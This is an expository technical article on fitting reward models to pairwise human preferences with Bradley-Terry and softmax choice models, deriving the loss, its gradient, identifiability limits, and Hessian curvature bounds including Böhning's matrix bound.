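# Fitting Reward Models to Pairwise Preferences: The Curvature of the Likelihood and the Stability of the Fit

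## From human choices to a likelihood over rewards

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers of language models train it on human judgements and then use it in place of human judges, most often in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model until its responses earn high rewards. The judgements are usually comparisons between responses, because people are bad at scoring responses directly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that their labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores in early experiments, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

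Inferring rewards from choices requires a formula for the probability of each choice given the rewards. Fitting the reward model then means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The misfit between rewards and choices can be pictured as the height of a surface, whose slope and curvature determine which search methods reach the lowest point and how fast.

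### Bradley-Terry and the softmax choice model

For two options the usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a search, so most authors work with the logarithm $r_i=\log\pi_i$, which can be any real number. This is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

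$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The difference $r_i-r_j$ is the reward gap. It equals the log odds of the preference: a gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73 percent, a gap of 3 about 95 percent, and each further unit multiplies the odds by $e$, roughly 2.7.

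With more than two options the corresponding formula is the softmax choice model. If a person sees $K$ responses to a prompt $x$, the probability of picking response $k$ is

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

When $K=2$, the denominator has two terms and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) writes the model in this form for language-model responses, under the name Plackett-Luce. Strictly, Plackett-Luce is a model of full rankings. It applies the softmax formula repeatedly, first to choose the winner, then to choose the runner-up from what remains, and so on.

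The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the softmax model its best-known justification in 1959. His Choice Axiom requires that narrowing a menu leave the relative odds among the remaining options unchanged. If $p_T(i)$ is the probability of choosing $i$ from the full menu $T$, then the probability of choosing it from a smaller menu $S$ is $p_T(i)$ divided by the sum of $p_T(j)$ over all options $j$ in $S$. If we call $p_T(i)$ the strength of $i$, this is the softmax formula, and it holds for every menu. Conversely, choice probabilities that follow the formula satisfy the axiom, so the two are equivalent.

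Both models are in use. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four continuations, asked for the best one and fitted the softmax model (their paper prints the loss without its minus sign). OpenAI's InstructGPT team, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had labelers rank four to nine responses, split each ranking into all its pairs (6 to 36 of them) and applied Bradley-Terry to the pairs. Pairs from one ranking are not independent observations, so the result is only approximately a likelihood. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that, for rewards linear in known features, the estimates from the split version and from the true ranking likelihood both converge to the right answer, and that the true likelihood makes better use of the data as the sample grows.

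### The same formula from noisy judgements

Economists usually derive the softmax model differently, from random utility. Suppose a judge perceives each response as its reward plus an error, $U_k=r_k+\varepsilon_k$, and picks the response with the largest $U_k$. The error covers whatever the analyst cannot observe. EPFL's *Choice theory* lists unobserved attributes, unobserved variation in taste and measurement error among its sources. In annotation work, we can naturally interpret the error as the quirks of the particular annotator.

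Everything now depends on the distribution of the errors. Let them be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\varepsilon\le t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$. This is a lopsided bell curve that arises as the limit when one takes the maximum of many random quantities. Writing $a_k=e^{r_k}$, the perceived value of response $k$ satisfies

$$P(U_k\le t)=\exp(-a_k e^{-t}).$$

Response $k$ wins if its value lands at some $t$ and every rival's value falls below that $t$. The density of the first event is $a_k e^{-t}\exp(-a_k e^{-t})$, and the probability of the second is the product of $\exp(-a_j e^{-t})$ over the rivals. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so with $A=\sum_j a_j$ the probability that $k$ wins is

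$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}a_k e^{-t}\exp(-A e^{-t})\,dt=\int_0^\infty a_k e^{-Az}\,dz=\frac{a_k}{A},$$

after the substitution $z=e^{-t}$. That is the softmax formula exactly. For two options it follows that the difference of two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, which is where the S-curve comes from.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, address a concern about this last step. The difference between responses 1 and 3 must equal the difference between 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3. If we assume directly that these differences are logistic and treat the two being added as independent, we get a contradiction, because the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Gumbel errors on the individual responses avoid this because the two differences share response 2 and are therefore dependent.

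If the errors are normal instead of Gumbel, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which the normal cumulative distribution function replaces $\sigma$. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice. It also collects more than twenty motivations for Bradley-Terry, including exponential errors, a maximum-entropy argument and several sporting scenarios. Because so many different assumptions lead to the same formula, a good fit is weak evidence for any particular account of how a judge chooses.

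### The pairwise loss and its gradient

Take one comparison in which a person preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, and let $\Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ be the gap. The probability of what happened is $\sigma(\Delta)$. The pairwise loss is minus its logarithm,

$$\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)=\log(1+e^{-\Delta}),$$

and the loss for a dataset is the sum over its comparisons. Independent probabilities multiply and logarithms turn the product into a sum, so minimising this total is the same as maximising the likelihood. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging: maximising the average probability is a different problem with a different answer. Many authors report the mean loss instead of the sum. That divides every slope and every curvature by the number of comparisons and leaves the minimum where it was.

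The derivative with respect to the gap is

$$\ell'(\Delta)=-(1-\sigma(\Delta)),$$

minus the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. For a reward with parameters $\theta$, the chain rule turns this into

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big(\nabla_\theta r(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A gradient descent step therefore raises the reward of the preferred response relative to the other, in proportion to the model's error on that pair.

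| Gap in favour of the preferred response | Predicted probability of the choice made | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | −0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | −0.047 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

The gradient of a pair's log-likelihood with respect to the reward difference is close to 1 in size when the model confidently ranks the pair wrongly, and close to 0, but never exactly 0, when it confidently ranks the pair correctly. Because its size never exceeds 1, a single mislabelled comparison can do only limited damage in one step, though it may keep affecting the fit throughout training. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes this gradient as observed minus predicted, and notes that the Elo system for chess ratings takes the same gradient step after every game, with a fixed step length.

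The gradient behaves similarly for the softmax choice model. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of option $k$ is the option's predicted probability, minus 1 if the person chose it. A gradient descent step therefore raises the reward of the chosen option and lowers the rewards of all the others, most for those with the highest predicted probabilities.

Take a small case, the nine-to-one example, with two responses and ten comparisons. People preferred the first response nine times and the second once. With $\Delta$ the reward of the first minus that of the second, the total loss is

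$$L(\Delta)=9\log(1+e^{-\Delta})+\log(1+e^{\Delta}),$$

and its slope is

$$L'(\Delta)=-9\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))+\sigma(\Delta)=10\,\sigma(\Delta)-9.$$

The slope vanishes when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.9$, so the model reproduces the observed frequency. Solving for the gap gives $\Delta=\log(0.9/0.1)=\log 9\approx 2.197$. The loss there is about 3.25, against $10\log 2\approx 6.93$ at a gap of zero. At the minimum the nine agreeing comparisons each pull with a force of 0.1 and the dissenting one pulls back with 0.9. (Had the first response won all ten, the slope would be $10\,\sigma(\Delta)-10$, which is negative at every finite gap.)

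Real labels are noisier than this example. In the InstructGPT work, pairs of labelers from the training group agreed about 73 percent of the time. If every comparison had the same reward gap and labelers chose independently, that agreement rate would correspond to one response winning about 84 percent of the time, a gap of roughly 1.6. Actual gaps vary a good deal from pair to pair, so this figure only indicates the order of magnitude.

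### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding 5 to every reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss don't change either. In the nine-to-one example, rewards of 2.197 and 0 fit exactly as well as 7.197 and 5. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common conventions for removing this ambiguity, which are either to make the rewards sum to zero or to fix one item's reward at zero. The InstructGPT team added a constant to the rewards so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

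When people compare only responses to the same prompt, the freedom is much larger. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this in one line by replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)+c(x)$, where $c$ is any function of the prompt, so that $c(x)$ cancels from every gap. Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary zero, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another. No comparison has directly tested the offset a trained network learns between two prompts. Comparisons across prompts would link their zeros, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in the usual same-prompt restriction.

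Temperature is a subtler matter. Suppose the judges' errors have a spread $\tau$, so that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choices are. Choices approach a coin toss as $\tau$ grows, and the probability that the better response wins approaches 1 as $\tau$ shrinks towards zero. Doubling $\tau$ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choice data cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the rewards. Nine wins out of ten could come from careful judges and a modest difference in quality, or from careless judges and a large difference. In *Note on the scale parameter*, Bierlaire explains that when rewards are weighted sums of features, only the product of the inverse temperature and each weight is identifiable, and that the usual remedy is to set the inverse temperature to 1.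 He adds that the scale still exists even though it cannot be estimated, which matters when someone applies the fitted model in a new context.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, but rescaling the rewards generally changes it unless the temperature $\tau$ is rescaled by the same factor. In the nine-to-one example, doubling the gap with $\tau$ held at 1 moves the predicted probability from 0.9 to about 0.988, and the loss rises. For the same reason, normalising rewards to unit variance, as Ziegler and colleagues did to keep the scale consistent across training, preserves the ranking of responses but alters the implied choice probabilities unless the temperature compensates. From here on, $\tau=1$.

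### Tables, linear rewards and neural networks

In a score table, the rewards are still just numbers attached to items, with one free parameter per item and no features. This is the setting Zermelo studied, and it is also used for leaderboards that rank language models by letting people vote between two anonymous answers. Sun and colleagues cite the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. The gradient of the loss with respect to an item's score is the item's expected number of wins under the current scores minus its observed number, so at the minimum the two are equal for every item.

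A table is useless for scoring individual responses. Each response typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses bring only $N/2$ comparisons, and a table would say nothing about a response written tomorrow. The remedy is to compute rewards from features. A linear reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response,

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ might list the length of the response, whether it contains code, or the coordinates of a text embedding. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to work by Springall in 1973. The gap is then $\theta^\top(\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l))$, and fitting becomes ordinary logistic regression on differences of features. Any feature of the prompt alone, such as its length, subtracts to zero in same-prompt data, and the data leave its weight undetermined. A score table is formally a special case, with one indicator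 feature per item.

Most reward models for RLHF are neural. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, a language model processes the prompt and response, and a small linear layer maps its internal representation at the last token to a single number. If training adjusted only this layer, the reward would be linear, with the network's representation as its features. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network too, so the features change while their weights are being learned. The pairwise loss is the same function of the reward gap in all three settings, but the gap is linear in the parameters only for tabular and linear rewards, and most of the clean theorems depend on this linearity.

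### What the model takes for granted about people

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a single score and that the difference between two scores determines how often one response beats the other. Preferences are therefore strongly transitive. If $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, each at least half the time, then $i$ must beat $k$ at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The log odds must also sum to zero around any loop of comparisons. With $n$ responses, the model has only $n-1$ free score differences to fit $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, so ten responses give nine differences and 45 probabilities.

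The model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in nine out of ten comparisons. The three log odds sum to $3\log 9$ around the loop, but any set of rewards forces them to sum to zero. Each item wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so by the rule about expected wins, the best fit gives all three equal rewards. The model then predicts a probability of one half for every pair, even though people chose nine to one. Information is also lost when raters disagree. If half strongly favour A and the other half favour B just as strongly, the pooled fit gives a reward gap near zero, which matches neither group's preferences.

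The softmax model inherits another weakness from Luce's axiom. A traveller who is indifferent between a car and a red bus picks each half the time. If a blue bus is added that differs from the red one only in its paint, all three rewards are equal and the formula gives each option a probability of one third, although intuitively the car should stay at one half. The same problem arises when two of four sampled responses are near copies.

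How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. To pick the best of several responses, it needs only to order them correctly, so the exact form of the choice curve is secondary, as Sun and colleagues argue. RLHF as Ziegler and colleagues run it subtracts from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, so the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. In both cases, these objections concern what the fitted rewards mean. Once the labels are collected, the loss is a definite function of the rewards, and its slopes and curvature follow from the formula whether or not the labelers choose as the model assumes.

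### A vocabulary for curvature

The nine-to-one example illustrates most of the geometry if we treat it as a score table with two parameters, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and plot the loss as a height above the plane. The surface is a long trough. The loss is constant along its length because raising both rewards by the same amount keeps the gap between them fixed. From the bottom of the trough, moving the rewards in opposite directions changes the gap and increases the loss.

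The **Hessian** is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For any direction $v$ of unit length, $v^\top H v$ measures how sharply the surface bends along $v$. If $c$ denotes the second derivative of the loss with respect to the gap, the trough has

$$H=c\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If a matrix only scales a nonzero vector, the vector is an eigenvector of the matrix and the scaling factor is its **eigenvalue**. A Hessian has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The largest and smallest eigenvalues are the largest and smallest curvatures in any direction. Here the eigenvalue is 0 along the trough, in the direction $(1,1)$, and $2c$ across it, in the direction $(1,-1)$.

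**Matrix ordering** compares curvature in every direction. We write $A\preceq B$ when $v^\top A v\le v^\top B v$ for every $v$, or equivalently when $B-A$ has no negative eigenvalue. If we draw the two matrices as bowls resting on the same point, the wall of $B$ is nowhere below the wall of $A$. Some pairs of matrices have no order. For example, a bowl that is steep from north to south and another that is steep from east to west cross, so neither is above the other everywhere.

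A function is **convex** if the line segment between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. For a smooth function, this is equivalent to $0\preceq H$ everywhere, which means the function doesn't curve downwards in any direction. Any point where a convex surface is level is therefore a global minimum, though there can be many such points, as in the trough.

A **majoriser** of the loss at the current point is a simpler function that equals the loss there and lies on or above it everywhere else. It is like a steep bowl whose side rests on the loss surface at the current point. The bottom of the bowl is easy to find and no higher than the point of contact. Since the loss lies on or below the bowl, the loss there is also no higher than at the current point.

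## How the loss curves: the Hessian and its upper bounds

A step down the slope is sure to lower the loss only if the slope does not change too much along the way, and the second derivative measures how fast it changes. For one comparison the slope with respect to the gap is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, so the second derivative of the loss is the derivative of the logistic function:

$$\ell''(\Delta)=\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{(1+e^{-\Delta})^2}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}\cdot\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=p(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma(\Delta).$$

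Completing the square gives $p(1-p)=\tfrac14-(p-\tfrac12)^2$, so the curvature is at most 1/4. It equals 1/4 only when the gap is zero, where $p=\tfrac12$.

| Gap | Predicted probability | Curvature $p(1-p)$ | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.02% |

Changing the sign of the gap $\Delta$ only swaps $p$ and $1-p$, so the curvature stays the same. When $|\Delta|$ is large, the curvature is close to $e^{-|\Delta|}$, so no positive lower bound holds for all gaps.

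The curvature does not depend on which response won. The two possible losses for a pair are $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ and $\log(1+e^{\Delta})$. The second equals the first plus $\Delta$, and a linear term adds no curvature. In the nine-to-one example, the second derivative of the total loss is $10\,p(1-p)$, which is 2.5 at a gap of zero and 0.9 at the best fit. If the ten comparisons had split five to five, the slope at each gap would have been different, but the curvature would have been unchanged.

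Bradley-Terry is special in that the curvature does not depend on which item won. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, where the difference has a normal error with standard deviation 1, a reward gap of 2 gives a curvature of about 0.11 if the favourite won and 0.89 if it lost. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) covers a broad class of models, so it has to treat the Hessian as a random matrix that depends on the outcomes.

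To get from the gap to the parameters, suppose the gap is linear in them, $\Delta=z^\top\theta$ for a fixed vector $z$. The chain rule then gives one comparison the Hessian

$$p(1-p)\,zz^\top,$$

where $zz^\top$ is the matrix with entries $z_az_b$. Since $v^\top zz^\top v=(z^\top v)^2\ge 0$, every comparison contributes a surface that curves upwards or not at all, and the total loss is convex. Score tables and linear rewards differ only in what $z$ is. (For a neural reward the gap itself bends as the parameters move, which adds a second term.)

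### Score tables: the Hessian is a Laplacian

Fang and colleagues point out that a score table is a logistic regression whose feature vector for a comparison of $i$ with $j$ is $e_i-e_j$, a vector with 1 in place $i$, −1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. If people compared $i$ and $j$ a total of $m_{ij}$ times and the current scores give $i$ a probability $p_{ij}$ of winning, the Hessian is

$$H=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top,\qquad w_{ij}=m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}).$$

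A matrix built this way is the Laplacian of a graph with edge weights $w_{ij}$. Its $i$-th diagonal entry is the total weight of the edges at node $i$, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $-w_{ij}$. For three items,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_{12}+w_{13}&-w_{12}&-w_{13}\\-w_{12}&w_{12}+w_{23}&-w_{23}\\-w_{13}&-w_{23}&w_{13}+w_{23}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The comparison graph also has a Laplacian $L$ whose weights are the plain counts $m_{ij}$. Multiplying each count by $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ turns $L$ into the Hessian. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) writes the two matrices in this form (both divided by a constant) and calls the Hessian at the true scores the Fisher information, the usual measure of how much information the data provide about the parameters.

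Every row of a Laplacian sums to zero, so multiplying it by the vector of ones gives zero. That is the zero eigenvalue that shift invariance requires. The quadratic form shows the same thing,

$$v^\top Hv=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2,$$

because it depends only on differences between the entries of $v$. If the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every pair of items, this is the only flat direction. Same-prompt data break the graph into at least one separate piece per prompt, and each piece brings its own zero eigenvalue, the matrix counterpart of the arbitrary zero that each prompt has.

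Since $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\le\tfrac14$, every term of the quadratic form is at most a quarter of the corresponding term for $L$. Hence

$$H\preceq\tfrac14L$$

at every setting of the scores. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019), in *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*, prove this bound and then reduce it to a single number. The largest eigenvalue of $L$ is at most $2d$, where $d$ is the number of comparisons involving the busiest item, so the curvature in any direction is at most $d/2$. In the nine-to-one example $d=10$, and the curvature at a gap of zero is exactly 5 in the direction that moves the two scores apart.

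An example shows how loose the matrix bound can be. Suppose people compared A with B ten times, B with C ten times and A with C four times, and the current scores are 2, 0 and 0. Then $w_{12}\approx1.05$, $w_{13}\approx0.42$ and $w_{23}=2.5$. The two nonzero curvatures of the loss are about 2.1 and 5.8, while those of $\tfrac14L$ are 4.5 and 7.5. The cruder bound $d/2$ is 10. If all three scores were equal, the Hessian would equal $\tfrac14L$.

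Ties and priors both change the bound. In the Rao-Kupper model, which extends Bradley-Terry to allow ties, the probability of a tie contains two logistic factors. One tie can therefore curve the loss as much as two comparisons, so Vojnovic and colleagues get a bound of $\tfrac12L$. They also study fits with a Gamma prior on the strengths, which adds a multiple of $e^{r_i}$ to the $i$-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. That term can grow without limit, so their bound for the penalised loss holds only for scores within a stated range.

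### Curvature as conductance

The Laplacian also describes an electrical network in which each item is a junction and each $w_{ij}$ is the conductance of the wire between items $i$ and $j$. Ten comparisons of evenly matched responses give a wire a conductance of 2.5, while ten comparisons at a gap of 5 give it a conductance of 0.066.

The effective resistance between two items is the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole network between them. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that this resistance, with conductances computed at the true rewards, is approximately the variance of the fitted reward gap between the two items. The result holds as the number of items grows, provided that the true rewards stay within a fixed range and the graph is well enough connected relative to the resistance between the pair.

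If the true rewards in the three-item example are 2, 0 and 0, the four direct comparisons of A with C would alone leave a variance of $1/0.42\approx2.4$ in the estimated gap between them. The path through B adds a conductance of 0.74, which lowers the effective resistance, and therefore the variance, to about 0.86. These variances are only rough with so few comparisons, but an extra comparison anywhere in the network never raises a resistance. Where the loss is nearly flat along some reward gap, the data determine that gap poorly, whichever algorithm is used to fit the model.

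### Linear rewards: a covariance of feature differences

For a linear reward, $z$ is the difference between the features of the two responses, $z_n=\phi(x_n,y_{w,n})-\phi(x_n,y_{l,n})$ for comparison $n$, and

$$H=\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,z_nz_n^\top\;\preceq\;\tfrac14\sum_n z_nz_n^\top.$$

Divided by the number of comparisons, the right-hand sum is a covariance matrix of feature differences. The Hessian is a weighted version in which comparisons with a large predicted gap get little weight. Computing a covariance normally involves subtracting the mean, which is unnecessary here because swapping the two responses turns $z$ into $-z$ and leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged. We can therefore suppose that a coin toss decides which response comes first, which makes the expected difference zero.

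Suppose there are two features, length in hundreds of words and number of code blocks, and three comparisons with differences $(3,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The upper bound is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}14&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.5&0.25\\0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and the Hessian equals it when both weights are zero, since every predicted probability is then one half. The loss curves seven times as sharply in the length weight as in the code weight. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words would raise the entry 3.5 to 35,000 without changing anything about the responses or the judgements. So the curvature that an optimiser meets is partly an accident of units.

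When both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, the loss is flat in the weight of any feature that depends only on the prompt, so the Hessian's row and column for that weight are zero. If two features always differ by the same amount between the two responses, the loss is also flat in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other equally. If no difference vector is longer than $R$, the bound simplifies to a single number, $R^2/4$ for the mean loss. This is convenient for features such as embeddings with a known maximum length, but it doesn't show which directions are steep.

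### Softmax over several responses

When a person picks response $k$ out of $K$, the loss is $-r_k+\log\sum_je^{r_j}$. The first term is straight, so all the curvature comes from the second, whose derivative with respect to $r_i$ is the predicted probability $p_i$. Differentiating $p_i=e^{r_i}/\sum_je^{r_j}$ with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial r_i}=p_i-p_i^2,\qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial r_j}=-p_ip_j\quad(j\ne i).$$

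In matrix form the Hessian is

$$H=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top,$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As with pairs, the person's actual choice has dropped out. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.15&-0.10\\-0.15&0.21&-0.06\\-0.10&-0.06&0.16\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of this matrix sum to zero, and it is again the Laplacian of a graph, which here joins every pair of options on the menu with weight $p_ip_j$.

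The quadratic form has a simple meaning. Imagine drawing a response at random, response $i$ with probability $p_i$, and reading off the number $v_i$. Then

$$v^\top Hv=\sum_ip_iv_i^2-\Big(\sum_ip_iv_i\Big)^2$$

is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the variance of the number drawn. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex. It is zero only when all the $v_i$ are equal, because every $p_i$ is positive. The online note *Multinomial Logistic Regression* proves convexity by another route, from the fact that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sizes of the other entries in its row put together.

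The variance also yields the upper bound. Let $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest entries of $v$, and let $c$ be the point halfway between them. The variance is the smallest possible mean squared distance from a fixed number, so it is at most the mean squared distance from $c$, and no entry is further from $c$ than half the range. Therefore

$$v^\top Hv\le\frac{(v_{\max}-v_{\min})^2}{4}\le\frac{v_{\max}^2+v_{\min}^2}{2}\le\frac12\,\|v\|^2.$$

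The middle step uses $(v_{\max}+v_{\min})^2\ge0$, and the last step holds because $\|v\|^2$ includes both $v_{\max}^2$ and $v_{\min}^2$. So no eigenvalue of the softmax Hessian exceeds 1/2, however many options there are.

All three inequalities become equalities only when two options each have probability 1/2 and the rest have none. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so with more than two options the curvature can approach 1/2 but never reach it. Equal rewards give $H=\tfrac1K(I-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top)$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is $1/K$, which equals the upper bound of 1/2 only for a pair. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labelers four continuations, so the largest curvature is 1/4 at equal rewards and can rise towards 1/2 if training raises the rewards of two continuations above the others by similar amounts.

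### Böhning's matrix bound

The number 1/2 says $H\preceq\tfrac12I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. De Leeuw (2008), in *Multidimensional Sharp Quadratic Majorization*, uses this form and calls majorisation with it easy. But it allows a curvature of 1/2 in the direction $\mathbf 1$, where the true curvature is always zero. A tighter bound removes the waste:

$$\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\;\preceq\;\frac12\Big(I-\frac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big).$$

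Multiplying a vector by the matrix in brackets subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry. Böhning (1992) states the inequality in *Multinomial Logistic Regression Algorithm* and credits its proof to his 1988 paper with Bruce Lindsay.

With the variance formula the proof takes only a few lines. The right-hand side applied to a vector $v$ gives $\tfrac12\sum_i(v_i-\bar v)^2$, where $\bar v$ is the plain average of the entries. So the claim is that the variance of $v$ under the probabilities $p$ is at most this quantity, for every $v$. Replace $v$ by $u=v-\bar v\mathbf 1$. Subtracting a constant leaves a variance unchanged, so

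$$v^\top Hv=u^\top Hu\le\tfrac12\|u\|^2=\tfrac12\sum_i(v_i-\bar v)^2,$$

where the inequality is the eigenvalue bound already proved. Since this holds for every $v$, it establishes the matrix ordering, not merely an ordering of largest eigenvalues.

Böhning fixes one option's reward at zero, which leaves $K-1$ free rewards, so his matrices have one fewer row and column. His version follows by taking only vectors $v$ whose entry for the fixed option is zero.

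No smaller multiple of the same matrix would work as a bound, because moving two responses apart can produce a curvature arbitrarily close to 1/2. In other directions the bound is loose. For example, $v=(3,-1,-1,-1)$ raises one response out of four and lowers the other three equally. The variance is at most 4, reached when the first response has probability one half, while the bound is 6.

The bound carries over to rewards with features. If the $K$ responses to a prompt have feature vectors $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ and the reward is linear, the Hessian of one choice is the covariance of the features under the model's choice probabilities, and

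$$H_\theta\preceq\frac12\sum_{k=1}^K(\phi_k-\bar\phi)(\phi_k-\bar\phi)^\top,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is their plain average. With two responses each feature vector lies half the difference $z$ away from the average, and the right-hand side is $\tfrac14zz^\top$, which is the pairwise bound again.

Böhning treats a related problem in which a fixed list of categories shares one feature vector $x$ and each category has its own weights. The bound there is the Kronecker product of his matrix and the sum of $xx^\top$ over the observations. *Multinomial Logistic Regression* presents the same result, but its last step infers the matrix ordering by comparing the largest and smallest eigenvalues. That inference fails in general, since two matrices can have the same largest eigenvalue without either bounding the other. The result is still correct, and Böhning derives it from the fact that taking the Kronecker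 product of two ordered matrices with the same positive semidefinite matrix preserves their order.

Rankings are a useful test of the bound. Suppose a labeler ranks nine responses, as some of InstructGPT's labelers did, and each response's reward is a free parameter.

- Splitting the ranking into its 36 pairs and summing their losses gives a maximum curvature of $9/4=2.25$, which occurs at equal rewards.
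- The ranking likelihood consists of eight successive softmax choices from a shrinking menu. Each contributes at most 1/2, so the total is at most 4. The loss approaches that value if the two responses ranked last have by far the highest rewards.

Vojnovic and colleagues bound the curvature for rankings by comparing probabilities one at a time, and get a factor of $e^{4\omega}$ for rewards between $-\omega$ and $\omega$. With $\omega=1$, their bound for one ranking of nine items is about 930. The bound serves their purpose of showing how curvature scales with the comparison counts, but it would be a poor guide to step size.

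### One quarter and one half

Bradley-Terry is the softmax model with two options, but the largest curvature was 1/4 in one derivation and 1/2 in the other because the curvature is taken along different axes. The value 1/4 is the maximum of $p(1-p)$, the second derivative with respect to the reward gap. The value 1/2 is the maximum of $2p(1-p)$, the curvature in the plane of the two separate rewards along the direction in which one rises and the other falls by the same amount.

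A step of length 1 in the steepest direction of that plane raises one reward by $1/\sqrt2$ and lowers the other by the same amount, so the gap changes by $\sqrt2$. Curvature scales with the square of that change, so a curvature of $\tfrac14$ in the gap becomes $2\times\tfrac14=\tfrac12$ in the rewards. Both numbers appear in Böhning's bound for two options, which has entries of $\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$ and a nonzero eigenvalue of $\tfrac12$.

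The distinction matters once many comparisons overlap. Applying the bound $\tfrac12I$ to each comparison in a score table and summing gives a diagonal matrix whose entry for each item is half the number of comparisons involving that item. This upper bound is valid and easy to invert, but it doesn't record which items were compared with each other. The bound $\tfrac14L$ retains this information and is never larger.

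### The constant for softmax in the machine-learning literature

A function is Lipschitz with constant $C$ if its output never moves more than $C$ times as far as its input. Softmax turns rewards into probabilities, and its matrix of derivatives, $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, is also the Hessian of the choice loss. The smallest Lipschitz constant for softmax under Euclidean distance is therefore the largest possible curvature of the loss, 1/2.

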